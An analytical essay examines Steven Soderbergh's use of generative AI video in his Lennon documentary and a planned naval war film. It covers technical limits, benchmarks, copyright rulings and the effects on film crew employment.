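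Video-to-video generation gives the artist more control because the model changes the appearance of an existing video while keeping its layout and motion. An animator could move five plain gray ship shapes through a simple 3D scene that uses the real camera's path, then have the model turn them into steel warships on a believable sea. Seedance 2.0 and some other newer systems accept this kind of video directly.

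The compositor then places the actor over the result, much as before. But a generated clip normally has no separate layers for ships, water and smoke. If Soderbergh wants the *Petrel* farther left, the artist has to cut it out and repaint the sea behind it, or change the input and generate the clip again, which may fix the *Petrel* but also alter the *Boston*.

So the savings would come mostly from detailed modeling, simulation, lighting and rendering. The team would still need to decide where the ships are and how the camera moves, and it would have the new job of checking every clip for mistakes. Generation looks most attractive for a ship that appears briefly in two or three shots. For the *Olympia*, which would presumably be on screen throughout the battle, a conventional model might well be cheaper. A sensible production would use both, which is consistent with Soderbergh's phrase "a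 lot of AI."

### Keeping a ship the same ship

Details can change during an AI-generated dream sequence without harm, but viewers need to recognize the ships to follow a battle. The American cruiser *Brooklyn*, which fought at Santiago, had three tall funnels. If the next shot shows it with two, some viewers will think it is a different ship, possibly a Spanish one.

Each ship's size on screen must also match its distance from the camera. If Dewey's ships had masts of equal height and were evenly spaced, with the camera the same distance ahead of the first ship, the second would look half as tall as the first, the third a third as tall, and so on. The *Petrel* should look smaller still, because it was a much smaller ship. A 3D scene produces these proportions automatically, but a video model has only learned what lines of ships tend to look like, so it can produce a convincing line in which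 the distances are impossible. It can also get the smoke wrong. When ships share a course and speed in a steady wind, their funnel smoke should lean in the same direction, including after the film cuts to another angle.

Soderbergh would want most of his fleet on the horizon, but small, distant ships are difficult for AI to render consistently. In the compressed video that Meta's Movie Gen works on, a warship 40 pixels long covers only five points, and a gun barrel can be much thinner than one point. The software has to reconstruct such details when it expands the clip, and it may not reconstruct them identically each time. Higher resolution helps, and newer models may compress video differently.

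AI could also get historical details wrong. Dewey had his ships repainted from white to gray shortly before Manila Bay. The Spanish cruiser *Cristóbal Colón* went into battle at Santiago without its main guns, which Spain had never installed. An AI model trained on pictures of similar cruisers could easily add the guns, and the result would look more correct than an accurate image. Conventional artists make historical mistakes too, but an expert can find them by inspecting a single model of the ship, whereas generated clips have to be checked one by one.

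Soderbergh told Deadline that a sea battle differs from a dinner-table scene because viewers know it is a visual effect. That is a fair reason to think they will forgive AI there. But he also said that he wants to believe in a film's world, and that technology that seems "unnecessary and worse" would stop him from believing in it. A ship's funnel that disappears between shots would have that effect.

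### How researchers measure consistency and physics

VBench, a widely used set of tests introduced in 2023, includes a score for "subject consistency". Software converts each frame into a list of numbers that describes what the frame shows. It then measures how similar each frame's list is to those of the first frame and the frame just before it, and averages the results. Many models have scored above 90 percent, but the score covers a single clip, so it doesn't test whether the *Baltimore* looks like the same ship from one shot to the next. Even within a clip, a ship could lose a gun without changing the numbers much.

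In January 2025, Motamed and colleagues published Physics-IQ, a stricter test of physical accuracy. They filmed 66 simple experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets, recording each twice from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A video model receives the first three seconds, or just a single frame, and generates the next five seconds. The researchers then compare where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos. A score of 100 means that the generated video matches the real one as closely as two real recordings of the same experiment match each other.

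Google's VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10, although another AI model found its videos the hardest to tell from real ones. Anyone choosing shots by eye may therefore pick the most convincing water over water that moves more realistically.

Scores rose quickly after that. In April 2025 the Chinese company Sand AI reported that its model MAGI-1 scored 56 when it continued a video and 30 when it started from one image. The gap supports using moving references for Soderbergh's ships, because a still doesn't show speed. These results are well over a year old and don't limit what he could use in 2027. The experiments were also small and filmed with a fixed camera, so even a perfect score would not prove that a model could handle a cruiser's wake.

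### Productions that have tried it

The best-known claim about savings comes from Netflix. In July 2025 its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said that *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction series, had used generative AI for a shot of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. He said the team had finished the sequence ten times faster than they could have with traditional tools, and that the show could not have afforded conventional effects.

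This is encouraging for Soderbergh, who also has a large event to film and not enough money. But Sarandos gave no dollar figure, and he was speaking for a company that benefits from cheaper effects. A building collapse is also much easier to make than a sea battle, because it happens once, dust hides much of it, and the building doesn't have to reappear intact from another angle. Finishing one such sequence ten times faster is little evidence of how AI would handle a fleet that has to stay recognizable for twenty minutes.

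Doug Liman's *Killing Satoshi*, a film about the creator of bitcoin, is closer in size to what Soderbergh may have in mind. Zemler (2026), in *Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie Starring Casey Affleck*, put its cost at $70 million and listed Gal Gadot and Pete Davidson among the cast. A film made with AI can therefore still be expensive, but working out whether AI saved money would require a credible budget for the same film made conventionally. Stars cost the same in front of a generated background, and Soderbergh is counting on a strong cast to get his film funded.

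Libertad Digital's *Antonio Banderas dará vida a Hernán Cortés en un filme épico* (2026) reported in October that Banderas would play the conquistador in an upcoming historical epic from Utopai Studios that also uses AI. The director, Paul Mignot, shot it in Paris, although the story follows the 1519 expedition to Mexico. The production therefore has to put real actors into a distant place and period, which is much of what Soderbergh wants to do. Once people can see how well the actors fit their surroundings, the film could give him a better comparison than a collapsing building.

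Soderbergh has said he doesn't know whether audiences will accept the result. He asked Deadline whether viewers would have an "allergic reaction" to supposedly real material once they knew that AI had generated it, and said he wanted more people to use the technology so that he could find out. In June 2026, *George Washington Biopic Slammed for Reportedly Using AI by Viewers and Critics* (Tan, 2026) described the anger at *Young Washington*, which had not yet come out. People were objecting to a report that the film used AI, so the episode doesn't show how they would respond to a good battle scene. But it suggests that Soderbergh, who announced his use of AI before he had a budget, will meet some of that reaction long before anyone sees his film.

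## What is Soderbergh's case for using AI, and does it hold?

Part of Soderbergh's case holds. He has good reasons for trying AI himself, and a fair case for using it in the Lennon documentary if you accept that he had little money left and wanted new images for the abstract passages. He is much less convincing when he offers his own practice as a rule for others or says that AI models learn from films much as he does.

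Soderbergh told ArtReview that anybody considering AI should ask, "is it necessary? And is it better?" His other arguments concern fear, supervision, artistic influence and the value of imperfection. He made them in interviews over more than a year, and changed some of them during that time.

### Fear and understanding

Soderbergh's best-known argument is that he fears only what he does not understand, so he felt obliged to try AI. *The Best Version of the Thing* (Lee, 2026) quotes a firmer version: "disengagement is not an option." He reasoned that nobody can know what the technology is good for without experimenting, and that everyone will find out sooner if more people try. He told The Daily Beast that he didn't see the point of "refusing to look at it".

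This is a sound reason for a director to experiment. Techdirt's *Steven Soderbergh On AI In Films* (2026) similarly argued in his defense that when an artist like him finds a tool useful, people should take notice and not dismiss it out of hand. Using the software has taught Soderbergh things he could not have learned from reading about it, including how hard it is to describe the picture he wants.

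In BFI's *Nothing is a slam dunk anymore* (2025), Soderbergh said of AI that he wished "everybody who is threatened by it would play with it", because they would see how much it will never be able to do. But playing with it only helps if what they see is reassuring. A storyboard artist might try an image generator and find that it makes in a minute a drawing that takes her an hour. She would then understand the technology better and have more reason to worry.

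The A.V. Club objected that an acclaimed director is less likely to lose his job to AI than a writer or an animator, and that Soderbergh could have experimented in private. He has a reasonable answer to the second objection, since one thing he wants to learn is how audiences respond when they know that AI made what they are watching, and he can't learn that in private.

He has no similar answer about other people's jobs, and at Cannes he more or less conceded the point. He told the Associated Press that each department on a film would have a very different relationship with AI, and that his own would differ from a writer's, an actor's or a costume designer's. If he is right, a costume designer can conclude very little about their own job from the fact that he feels safe.

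His opinion about writers also shows how quickly this kind of reassurance can go out of date. In 2023, according to The Daily Beast's *No, Steven Soderbergh Isn't Even a Little Scared of AI*, he was not afraid of AI replacing writers because it had "no life experience" and had never been hungover or made a meal for anybody it loved. By January 2025 he thought writers should feel threatened. AI still had no life experience, but it had presumably become better at writing, which is what writers had been worried about.

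Soderbergh also told ArtReview that people's worries about AI in the rest of their lives are "bleeding into" the argument about films. That is probably true, but those worries are hard to separate from the argument about his own films because Meta supplied the tools. Someone who distrusts Meta for reasons unrelated to cinema still has a relevant reason to dislike the arrangement.

### Necessary for what?

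Soderbergh has said he needed AI, but not always for the same purpose. He told ArtReview that he had no money to hire anybody and that without AI, "I can't even finish it." TheWrap's critic also reported him as insisting that he could not have made the film without AI. He could have finished a film without it by covering the abstract passages with archival material, but he didn't have the money to finish the film he wanted that way.

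By Cannes, Soderbergh had reworded the test in a way that fits this better. He told the Associated Press that he asked whether AI was "the only way to accomplish what I want to see". This version is easier to pass, because a director can describe what he wants as narrowly as he likes. AI may well be the only way to get a caveman winking by a fire with almost no money, but there are plenty of ways to give viewers something worth looking at while Lennon talks about traditional ideas of maleness.

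The new wording also makes the second test almost redundant, because if there is only one way to get a picture, it is automatically the best way. The director then only has to decide whether the picture is worth having. For the Lennon film, that means comparing the AI sequences with what Soderbergh could have used instead.

Soderbergh could have used more archival material. At the pace of the rest of the film, about 116 more photographs and clips would have filled the gap, and he already had more than 1,000. His choice was a matter of taste, though an understandable one, since viewers who have watched hundreds of photographs may welcome a change.

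A plain screen would have cost nothing. Derek Jarman's *Blue* (1993) is 79 minutes of unchanging blue with voices, music and sound effects. Jarman was losing his sight to an AIDS-related illness when he made it, so the empty screen had a meaning it would not have in a film about Lennon. Still, *Blue* is good evidence that people will sit in a cinema and listen. Soderbergh told the Associated Press that he needed to "follow them in flight visually" or he was not doing his job. That seems too strict. A few dark pauses might have worked well in such a busy film, although ten minutes of them would probably have felt like a fault.

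Soderbergh had already cut more than an hour from the recording, and he could also have cut the passages he had no pictures for. But those were the passages in which Lennon and Ono discussed ideas, and Soderbergh told Filmmaker Magazine that Sean Lennon worried that young people had no idea what his father stood for. Cutting the ideas because they were hard to illustrate would have done little to help with that, and it is the alternative Soderbergh was most clearly right to avoid.

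Critics most readily mention animation as an alternative. TheWrap compared the AI sequences to *Yellow Submarine*, the animated Beatles film from 1968, and The A.V. Club complained that the Beatles had worked out how to picture abstract ideas 50 years ago. *Yellow Submarine* required a large team of professional animators, and Soderbergh says he couldn't afford even a small one. However, he was comparing animators at full price with AI sequences that Meta had offered to complete. If an animation studio had made him the same offer, he could have called hand-drawn animation "necessary" for the same reason.

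Soderbergh's work on *The Christophers* suggests what he can do without an offer like Meta's. Some of its scenes take place fifteen years before the main story, and he told Lee that making the actors look younger with VFX was "not cheap". He considered relying on costumes and performance "sub-optimal", the same word he used about archival material for the Lennon film. While watching a rehearsal, he thought of filming the actors from behind instead. He came to like the result because viewers have to imagine the emotion on the faces, which he called "a more active image". The cases differ because he couldn't restage a conversation from 1980, but it is reasonable to wonder what he would have come up with for Lennon and Ono if Meta had not called.

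The test can be applied too strictly. The Film Verdict's *John Lennon* (2026) argues that the documentary has "no pressing reason to exist", because the full recording is already on social media. That standard would certainly make the AI unnecessary, along with the photographs, the editing and the director, and hardly any film would meet it.

The more serious problem is that Soderbergh's test of whether AI is necessary depends on the budget. He told The Daily Beast that on the war film he had to fit "eight pounds of sausage into a two-pound bag". That is a real constraint for him, but somebody sets the budget. If a studio gives a director half of what conventional effects would cost, the studio has made AI necessary, and the director can honestly pass the test. The test can help a director catch himself using AI for no good reason, but it would not restrain a company that wanted to spend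 less.

### Who decides what is better?

Soderbergh told Deadline, in remarks that GMX reproduced, that he was relying on an "instinctual sense of better". Directors choose lenses and actors in much the same way, and they aren't expected to survey anyone first.

Soderbergh does at least insist on comparing AI with other ways of making a film. In January 2025 he told The Daily Beast that if a director made a family drama entirely with AI and meant it to look real, he would want to know why, considering the effort involved, they hadn't just filmed it, perhaps in a day. He also compares alternatives when AI isn't involved. He filmed *Presence* entirely from the ghost's point of view because he thought every other way of doing it was worse.

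But he also told Lee that everything follows from "the best possible result for the viewer", and most viewers who have written about the Lennon film disliked its AI images. Screen Daily's critic complained of "egregious AI-created visual ugliness", and Kenigsberg called the images "technologically trendy clip art". The Associated Press was warm about the film as a whole but found them "fairly banal".

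Soderbergh had partly answered these reviews before they appeared. He told ArtReview that critics who have never made a film can't fully understand one, just as he couldn't explain the subtleties of a sport he had never played. This is a good reason to doubt a critic's account of how a scene was made, but it does little to answer the complaint that the scene is ugly, since most people who buy tickets have never made a film either.

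The reviews are imperfect evidence, though, because the critics knew which images came from AI. A year earlier, BFI had quoted Soderbergh as saying that this knowledge affects an audience's "interest and engagement". The critics also had no archival version to compare with the one they saw. Soderbergh could make one, show each version to a different test audience, and ask what they thought before telling them how he had made the images. This would fairly test whether the AI version is "better", and it would need only ten minutes of new editing.

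### A tool that "can't finish anything"

In January 2025 Soderbergh called AI's limitations "obvious and insurmountable". He told The Daily Beast that it could help him get to different versions of an idea faster but could not finish anything. By April 2026 he was using it to finish a film. He told The Daily Beast that month that he still valued AI for quick rough versions, but now also used it to create images that are impossible to shoot.

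Soderbergh has not explained the change, and he may not think there was one. He could have meant in 2025 that AI can't complete a scene without a person telling it what to do. He still believes that, and his experience with the Lennon film supports it. But if he meant that AI images would never be good enough for a finished film, he has changed his mind, and some of the critics at Cannes might say his earlier view was right.

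Soderbergh's milder claim, that AI can't finish a film on its own, is true but doesn't prove much, because a camera can't either. His statement that AI needs close human supervision describes the tools he used in the spring of 2026, and nothing in his account suggests that later tools will need as much. The need for a human also won't reassure crew members if one person can now do work that used to take six.

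Supervision matters more in deciding who made the images. Soderbergh told ArtReview that AI suits people who want a shortcut and are happy to call themselves the sole author of what comes out, and that "I'm not that person." The US Copyright Office draws a similar distinction. Its January 2025 report, *Copyrightability*, concluded that prompts alone, with the technology then available, do not give a person enough control to be the author of the result. A person can still claim copyright in what they add, such as how they select, arrange or alter the material.

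Under that approach, copyright protects Soderbergh's documentary as a whole because he and his editor chose and arranged everything in it. Protection for the individual AI clips is less certain. If somebody copied only the crying babies, Soderbergh might have to show that people did more to those images than describe them and pick the best version. His claim to be their author is stronger if he supervised the work closely. He has said that he gave notes and that the software often needed correcting, but notes may amount to further prompts.

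### Influence and copying

Soderbergh told ArtReview that he didn't see "much difference between what these learning models are doing and what I'm doing." He thinks every artist builds on other people's work. As an example, he often says that his own *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* might not exist without *Carnal Knowledge*, which Mike Nichols directed from a script by Jules Feiffer.

Soderbergh has changed his mind about what he owes the artists he takes from. In January 2025 he asked what he owed Feiffer and Nichols, and told The Daily Beast that they would say he owed them nothing. In 2026, when ArtReview asked him about ownership, he said that he owed John Schlesinger attribution for *The Christophers*, and "not pretending that I didn't steal" from him.

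Soderbergh couldn't credit the sources of his winking caveman even if he wanted to. Training a video model spreads the effect of each clip across billions of numerical settings, and there is no reliable way to trace a finished image back to the films that shaped it. He can name Schlesinger, by contrast, because he remembers watching *Sunday Bloody Sunday* before the shoot.

Soderbergh has re-edited other people's films for his own amusement, including a silent black-and-white *Raiders of the Lost Ark* with the score from *The Social Network*. He told ArtReview that he considers this fair as long as he doesn't present the work as something else or take money for it. AI companies would struggle to meet this rule too, because those that train models on unlicensed films usually charge for the result.

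Soderbergh anticipated this objection in 2025. When people tell him that AI companies are different because they work for profit, he answers that he does too, through a company called Populist Pictures. This is a good reply if training resembles being influenced by a film, since nobody thinks he should make *The Christophers* for free, but not if it resembles re-editing one, because he follows a stricter rule for his own re-edits. Training partly resembles both. The engineers copy whole films or clips, as he does when he re-edits, but the model normally produces something that is not in any of them.

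The difference in scale that people often cite between a model's training and a person's viewing may be smaller than it sounds. If the 100 million or so clips behind Meta's Movie Gen averaged ten seconds, they would run for about 278,000 hours. A person who watched two two-hour films every day for sixty years would watch 87,600 hours, about a third as much, and Soderbergh may not be far short of that himself. They differ more in output, since Soderbergh has been making about one or two films a year, while a popular model can serve millions of people at once.

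Consent is another difference. Soderbergh told The Daily Beast that he wouldn't care if someone fed his work to an AI system so that young filmmakers could get ideas in his style. He can consent to this for films whose rights he owns, but not on behalf of Schlesinger's heirs or an animator who needs the income from her style.

In the United States, the legal dispute is mostly about fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the material a new purpose.

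Two federal judges in California applied these factors to books in June 2025 and disagreed about a comparison very close to Soderbergh's. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model on books was fair use. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well will lead to competing books. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called that comparison "inapt" because a schoolchild can't produce countless competing works in almost no time. He still ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of market harm, but he warned that such copying would often be illegal.

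Neither decision let AI companies use pirated copies freely. Alsup held that Anthropic had no fair-use right to build a permanent library from pirated books, and the company later settled those claims for $1.5 billion. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). Soderbergh's comparison doesn't cover piracy, since he or someone else presumably paid for him to see *Carnal Knowledge*.

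The same article describes the Third Circuit's ruling of September 29, 2026, against ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a rival search tool, and the court held that this was not fair use. But the judges distinguished that tool from generative AI and left open whether training generative AI on copyrighted material is fair use. The ruling is a bad sign mainly for companies whose AI product competes directly with the service whose material they copied.

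The film studios' case against Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, is closer to Soderbergh's work. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed with its own suit that September. Midjourney argues that its training is fair use, and it is unclear whether the court had ruled on that defense by December 2026. The studios also object to the generator's output, and their complaint sets film stills beside Midjourney images of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions. Even if Soderbergh's analogy held, it would not protect those images, because a human director who put Darth Vader in a film without permission would face legal trouble too.

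Descriptions of the Lennon film don't suggest that it copies a character, so Soderbergh's legal risk from the images themselves looks small. Whether the training material was used with permission is less clear. Meta said that it trained Movie Gen on "licensed and publicly available" material, but a film can be publicly available without anyone having permission to copy it. Neither Meta nor Soderbergh has said what material the newer tools he used were trained on.

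He could have asked, and he has alternatives for the war film. In 2025, the American company Moonvalley released Marey, a video model that it says it trained only on licensed footage. Using a model like that would mean that the owners of the footage had agreed, though it would not produce a list of influences. Soderbergh evidently doesn't think he needs their agreement. Even if the courts decide that he is right about the law, he would still owe other filmmakers the attribution he says he owes Schlesinger.

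### The value of imperfection

Soderbergh's most hopeful argument, which he made to ArtReview, is that work with an individual's "idiosyncrasies and singularities" will become more valuable once anybody can make something polished. He called this a pendulum, and he doubted anyone who was certain that AI was a permanent change rather than part of a cycle.

Soderbergh makes this forecast with less confidence than the headlines about his optimism suggest. He thought it equally likely that people would look back in two years at "a weird phase" and that AI would become the normal way for creative people to work. That uncertainty makes the forecast a weak defense. It is also an odd reason to use AI, because if audiences are about to pay more for imperfection, a filmmaker might do better to start supplying it.

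Some evidence supports him. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reported six experiments with 2,965 people. Participants rated art lower when it was labeled as AI-made, even when they couldn't tell it apart from human work. They did so even if they believed a person had collaborated with the AI, which is how Soderbergh describes his own method. They also thought a work labeled as human-made was more creative after comparing it with one labeled as AI-made, which is the kind of premium he expects.

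But these people were responding to a label, which is different from preferring imperfection. Porter and Machery (2024) tested how people respond to poems without one in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. Participants who were not poetry experts could tell poems by famous poets from ChatGPT imitations only 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, people generally rated the smoother AI poems above the more idiosyncratic human ones, but they marked any poem down if they were told that AI had written it. Porter and Machery suspected that readers liked the AI poems because they were simpler and easier to understand.

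The experiments suggest that people may continue to value human work more highly as long as they know it is human. Visible flaws won't be enough to show that, because a filmmaker can ask an AI model for grain, a shaky camera and a slightly awkward frame. Soderbergh ought to find it plausible that knowing who made a work affects how people respond to it, since he told ArtReview that he had once considered directing a film under a false name to see how people would respond if they didn't know it was his.

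Evidence about films is thinner. The Next Web supports his position with a survey by Canva, which sells design software, in which 78 percent of consumers preferred creative work made by people. But the survey was about marketing, and people don't always buy what they tell surveys they prefer. In contrast, Thorbecke (2026), in *AI didn’t ruin these films. It made them possible*, describes going to an AI film festival expecting "slop" and being surprised by how much humanity she found. She is one viewer, and festivals choose their best entries, but her reaction suggests that people may dislike AI films less consistently than they dislike the idea of them.

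In 2025 Soderbergh told BFI that people were "kind of allergic" to AI taking over an art form, but by May 2026 he treated that as an open question.

### A line he has not found

In January 2025 Soderbergh told The Daily Beast that he objected to AI work meant to convince him it is real, but not to work "designed to never be that". That standard allows the dream images in the Lennon film but not the warships, which have to look real. By May 2026 he was distinguishing instead between scenes that depend on performance and scenes that viewers already know are visual effects. The new distinction is sensible, but it also happens to allow the film he wants to make next.

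Soderbergh expects to find the limit on using AI by watching somebody go past it. When people think a filmmaker has gone too far, he told Lee, his reaction is "that's good news", because "sometimes you need to know where the line is." This could work for questions of taste, since other directors will learn something if audiences walk out of a film with an AI cast. But audience reactions can't settle every objection. People might love a film whose makers trained their model on stolen footage, and nobody could judge from their applause whether that was fair to the people who shot the footage.

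At Cannes he told the Associated Press that he didn't think he had crossed the line with the Lennon film, though some people might disagree. He said nobody with enough "creative credibility" had yet gone "full-metal AI", and he thought someone needed to. He also said, "I don't know where my line is yet. I'm waiting to see."

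## Does this use of AI take work from film crews?

Soderbergh's use of AI in the Lennon documentary probably took little or no work from effects artists, because he did not have the money to hire them. The war film is harder to judge, because it could take work from effects artists, or it could employ a whole crew on a film that nobody would otherwise make. American film employment has fallen by more than a third since 2022, but most of that fall came before AI video tools were good enough to cause it.

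### "Nobody lost work here"

When ArtReview suggested that he could have hired people to make the images, Soderbergh said the sequences were essentially VFX and that he had never had the option of paying a group of people to create them. He concluded that "nobody lost work here."

Whether he is right depends on what he would have done without AI. AI took work from animators if he would otherwise have paid them to do it. But he says his only alternative was to use more archival material, which would not have given animators the work either.

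That alternative would also have created a little work. If finding, licensing and editing each of the 116 or so extra photographs and clips took two hours, the job would have taken one person about six weeks. The AI sequences needed people to describe shots, check the results and try again. At half a day for each of 117 five-second shots, that would have taken one person nearly 12 weeks. These times are guesses, but they suggest that the AI version may have employed people for longer than the archival version.

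Soderbergh gave a slightly different account in the Variety interview that Emanuel Levy reproduced. He said that ten years earlier he would have needed a visual effects house, then added, "No longer." That sounds like software replacing an effects house. It is consistent with "nobody lost work" only because this film couldn't have afforded one. A director with a healthy budget who made the same choice would be taking work from somebody.

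### What ten minutes of effects would cost

Neither Soderbergh nor Meta has said what artists would have charged for these sequences, but a rough estimate can indicate whether he could have afforded to hire them. According to US government figures, special effects artists and animators earned a median of $99,800 a year in May 2024, or about $1,920 a week. An effects company also pays for benefits, software, equipment and managers, so the estimate uses an assumed rate of twice the wage, or about $3,840 per person per week.

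The table covers all 582 seconds of AI images. The speeds and price per shot below are assumptions, and the speeds are for everyone involved, including designers, compositors and animators.

| Type of work | Assumption | Person-weeks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple animation | 10 finished seconds per person-week | 58 | $223,000 |
| Elaborate animation | 3 finished seconds per person-week | 194 | $745,000 |
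| Realistic VFX | 117 shots at $10,000 each | 305 | $1.17 million |

Two independent animated features suggest that the animation figures are about right. More than a hundred artists painted the frames of *Loving Vincent* (2017) in oils, and the 95-minute film cost about $5.5 million. At the same cost per minute, the Lennon sequences would cost about $560,000. *Flow* (2024), a Latvian film that won the Oscar for best animated feature, cost about €3.5 million for 85 minutes, which works out at about €400,000 for the Lennon sequences. Both productions could spread their starting costs over a whole feature, and they hired many of their artists in countries with lower wages than the United States.

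Even $223,000 is a lot for a documentary that was running out of money and had no distributor. Six artists would have needed about ten weeks to make the simple version and 32 weeks for the elaborate one. So Soderbergh's claim that he couldn't hire people to make all ten minutes is believable.

Soderbergh had options between ten minutes of animation and none. Two minutes of simple animation would have taken three artists four weeks and cost about $46,000, and he could have covered the other eight minutes with photographs. He could also have filmed some of the images. A crying baby is a good reason to avoid a real shoot, but a caveman winking by a fire needs one actor, a makeup artist, a few crew members and a free day.

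Creative Bloq similarly objected that a human animator or VFX artist could probably have made something suitable with enough time and resources. It cited the handmade stop-motion video that the actor Finn Wolfhard directed for a George Harrison song. The objection weakens the artistic case for AI more than it weakens the claim about jobs, because Soderbergh lacked the time and resources.

The documentary may still take some work from artists indirectly. Whatever Meta learned from the film can make its tools more useful to productions that do have money for artists. Soderbergh's contribution is probably small, because Meta could have found another tester. But the claim that nobody lost work here applies to only one film, and ArtReview had also asked whether cheap AI might make the industry harder to sustain in the long term. He replied that nobody knows yet how things will turn out.

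### The war film could go either way

The documentary had almost run out of money when the filmmakers started using AI. The war film doesn't have a final budget yet, so its backers can still decide how much to spend on artists. Soderbergh wants to use AI to create warships that, according to GMX, he says he can't afford. Effects companies ordinarily do this kind of work.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the film would employ 125 people for 20 weeks, or 2,500 person-weeks, not counting its effects artists. Suppose also that conventional effects would take 1,500 person-weeks and that AI would cut this to 500.

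If a studio would have paid for the conventional version anyway, AI removes 1,000 person-weeks of work, all from effects artists. If no studio would have paid for that version, and AI makes the film cheap enough to approve, AI creates 3,000 person-weeks of work, with 2,500 for actors, carpenters, costume makers and camera crews and 500 for effects artists.

Nobody knows which of these would happen, so it helps to think in terms of chances. Say the conventional film has a 30 percent chance of getting made and the AI version has a 50 percent chance:

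expected work without AI = 0.3 × (2,500 + 1,500) = 1,200 person-weeks

expected work with AI = 0.5 × (2,500 + 500) = 1,500 person-weeks

The crew as a whole can expect 25 percent more work, but the effects artists' expected work falls 44 percent, from 0.3 × 1,500 = 450 person-weeks to 0.5 × 500 = 250. They would break even only if AI raised the film's chance of being made from 30 percent to 90 percent. A carpenter and a digital modeler could therefore disagree about this film and both be right about their own interests.

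Soderbergh's difficulty in raising money makes it more likely that AI would create work. As of December 2026, there was no public sign of funding even for a version with cheaper battles, so it is hard to believe that a studio was ready to pay for expensive ones. But a studio that expects a director to use AI may offer less. A fair test would need an effects company's bid for making the battles conventionally and a studio's honest answer about whether it would have paid, and neither is public.

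Techdirt applied the hopeful version of this argument to the whole industry. It conceded that AI would probably replace some paid work at the margins, but argued that cheaper tools that need less skill would lead to more films. That would help crews if money is the main thing keeping films from being made. But Soderbergh told ArtReview that the adults who might enjoy mid-range films "are not leaving the house in big enough numbers" to make them profitable. Using AI to make those films cheaper wouldn't get more people to go out to see them.

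### Which jobs matter?

Soderbergh made a much broader prediction at Cannes, telling the Associated Press that AI can't do "most jobs that matter when you're making a movie" and never will (*Steven Soderbergh uses AI in documentary about John Lennon at Cannes*, Inquirer, 2026).

Soderbergh didn't say which jobs matter, so his claim would be difficult to disprove. If software took over the work of the people who paint out safety wires, he could reply that he had meant actors and production designers. He may also be too confident in saying "never" about a technology that is improving so quickly.

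People can lose work even if AI can't do anybody's whole job. Suppose a team of ten effects artists each work 40 hours a week. AI takes over tasks that used to fill 120 of their 400 hours, but checking and correcting its output takes 40. The team now needs 320 hours, which is eight people. Unless the studio orders more shots, two artists will have to look for other work.

Soderbergh was blunter in January 2025, when he told The Daily Beast that writers should feel threatened. He was less worried about actors, whose concerns he called "very solvable problems, in terms of language and usage". "Language" here meant the wording of union contracts, which he said was getting tighter. The wording has become tighter, although the actors' 2026 agreement leaves an important phrase undefined.

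Soderbergh also needs fewer people than most directors even without AI. He has shot and edited many of his own films, using the name Peter Andrews for cinematography and Mary Ann Bernard for editing. Few people would call that an attack on cinematographers, but it may help explain why he sees a tool that lets one person do more as freeing.

### American film jobs since 2022

The best long-run figures on film employment come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), which counts payroll jobs in American film and video production. Those jobs peaked at 289,100 in October 2022 and had fallen 36 percent, to 185,200, by February 2026.

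| Month | Jobs | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 289,100 | Peak |
| April 2023 | 251,800 | Last month before the writers' strike |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | Actors on strike |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | Partial recovery after the strikes |
| December 2024 | 200,600 | OpenAI released its Sora video model to the public |
| February 2026 | 185,200 | Preliminary figure |

More than a third of the fall came before the writers' strike, when AI video was mostly a curiosity. About 85 percent of it came before Sora's public release in December 2024. AI video can't have caused much of that earlier decline, though studios may have used AI for other work.

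The remaining 15 percent is 15,400 jobs, and even that number is uncertain. The count stayed below 200,000 throughout 2025 and was down to 186,700 in December. It jumped to 200,200 in January 2026, then fell to 185,200 in February, a figure the bureau may revise. AI could still have slowed a recovery, but we can't tell from these figures. They also leave out most freelancers who are legally self-employed, and companies that specialize in post-production and effects are counted in a different industry category. The series is therefore better evidence about film crews in general than about the people whose work is most like what Soderbergh wants AI to do.

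### Other reasons for the fall

Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), an annual study of California's creative economy, found that the state's employment in film, TV and sound had fallen 29.6 percent since late 2022, but concluded that AI was not responsible. It attributed the decline in film and television mainly to the end of "Peak TV", the years when streaming companies spent more on new shows than their subscribers brought in. The companies then cut their budgets and produced much less.

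Relocation made the job losses worse in California. The researchers used a shift-share analysis, which separates losses that match national trends in the same industries from those particular to the state. Across the whole creative economy, California lost 114,000 jobs, about 57,000 more than national trends would predict. The study points to the state's high costs, which encourage companies to put lower-paid jobs elsewhere.

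The researchers also found that the jobs AI could most easily affect had not shrunk the most. The quarter of creative jobs most exposed to AI grew faster than the rest of California's economy, while employment fell among actors and dancers, whose work is much less exposed.

This is good evidence that AI didn't cause the slump, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. The exposed group includes software developers, whose hiring is a poor guide to a storyboard artist's prospects. And if AI were reducing creative jobs at the same rate nationwide, a shift-share analysis would count the loss as part of the national industry trend.

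Gallup reached a similar conclusion from national data for 2017 to 2024. Earnings in the artistic jobs most exposed to AI changed much as they did in less exposed ones. Some exposed occupations had modestly weaker job growth in 2023. The data predate the current video tools.

Mergers and business failures have also eliminated jobs. After Skydance bought Paramount in 2025, the combined company planned to cut about 2,000 jobs in the United States. Effects artists were hurt most that year by the collapse of Technicolor, which owned the effects company MPC and employed thousands of people in several countries. Its management blamed a costly corporate separation, a slow recovery from the pandemic and a shortage of orders after the writers' strike.

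Writers have lost work for similar reasons. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) reported in 2025 that television writing jobs had fallen 42 percent in the 2023–24 season. Soderbergh may be right that writers should fear AI, but so far the bigger threat to their jobs has been studios ordering fewer shows.

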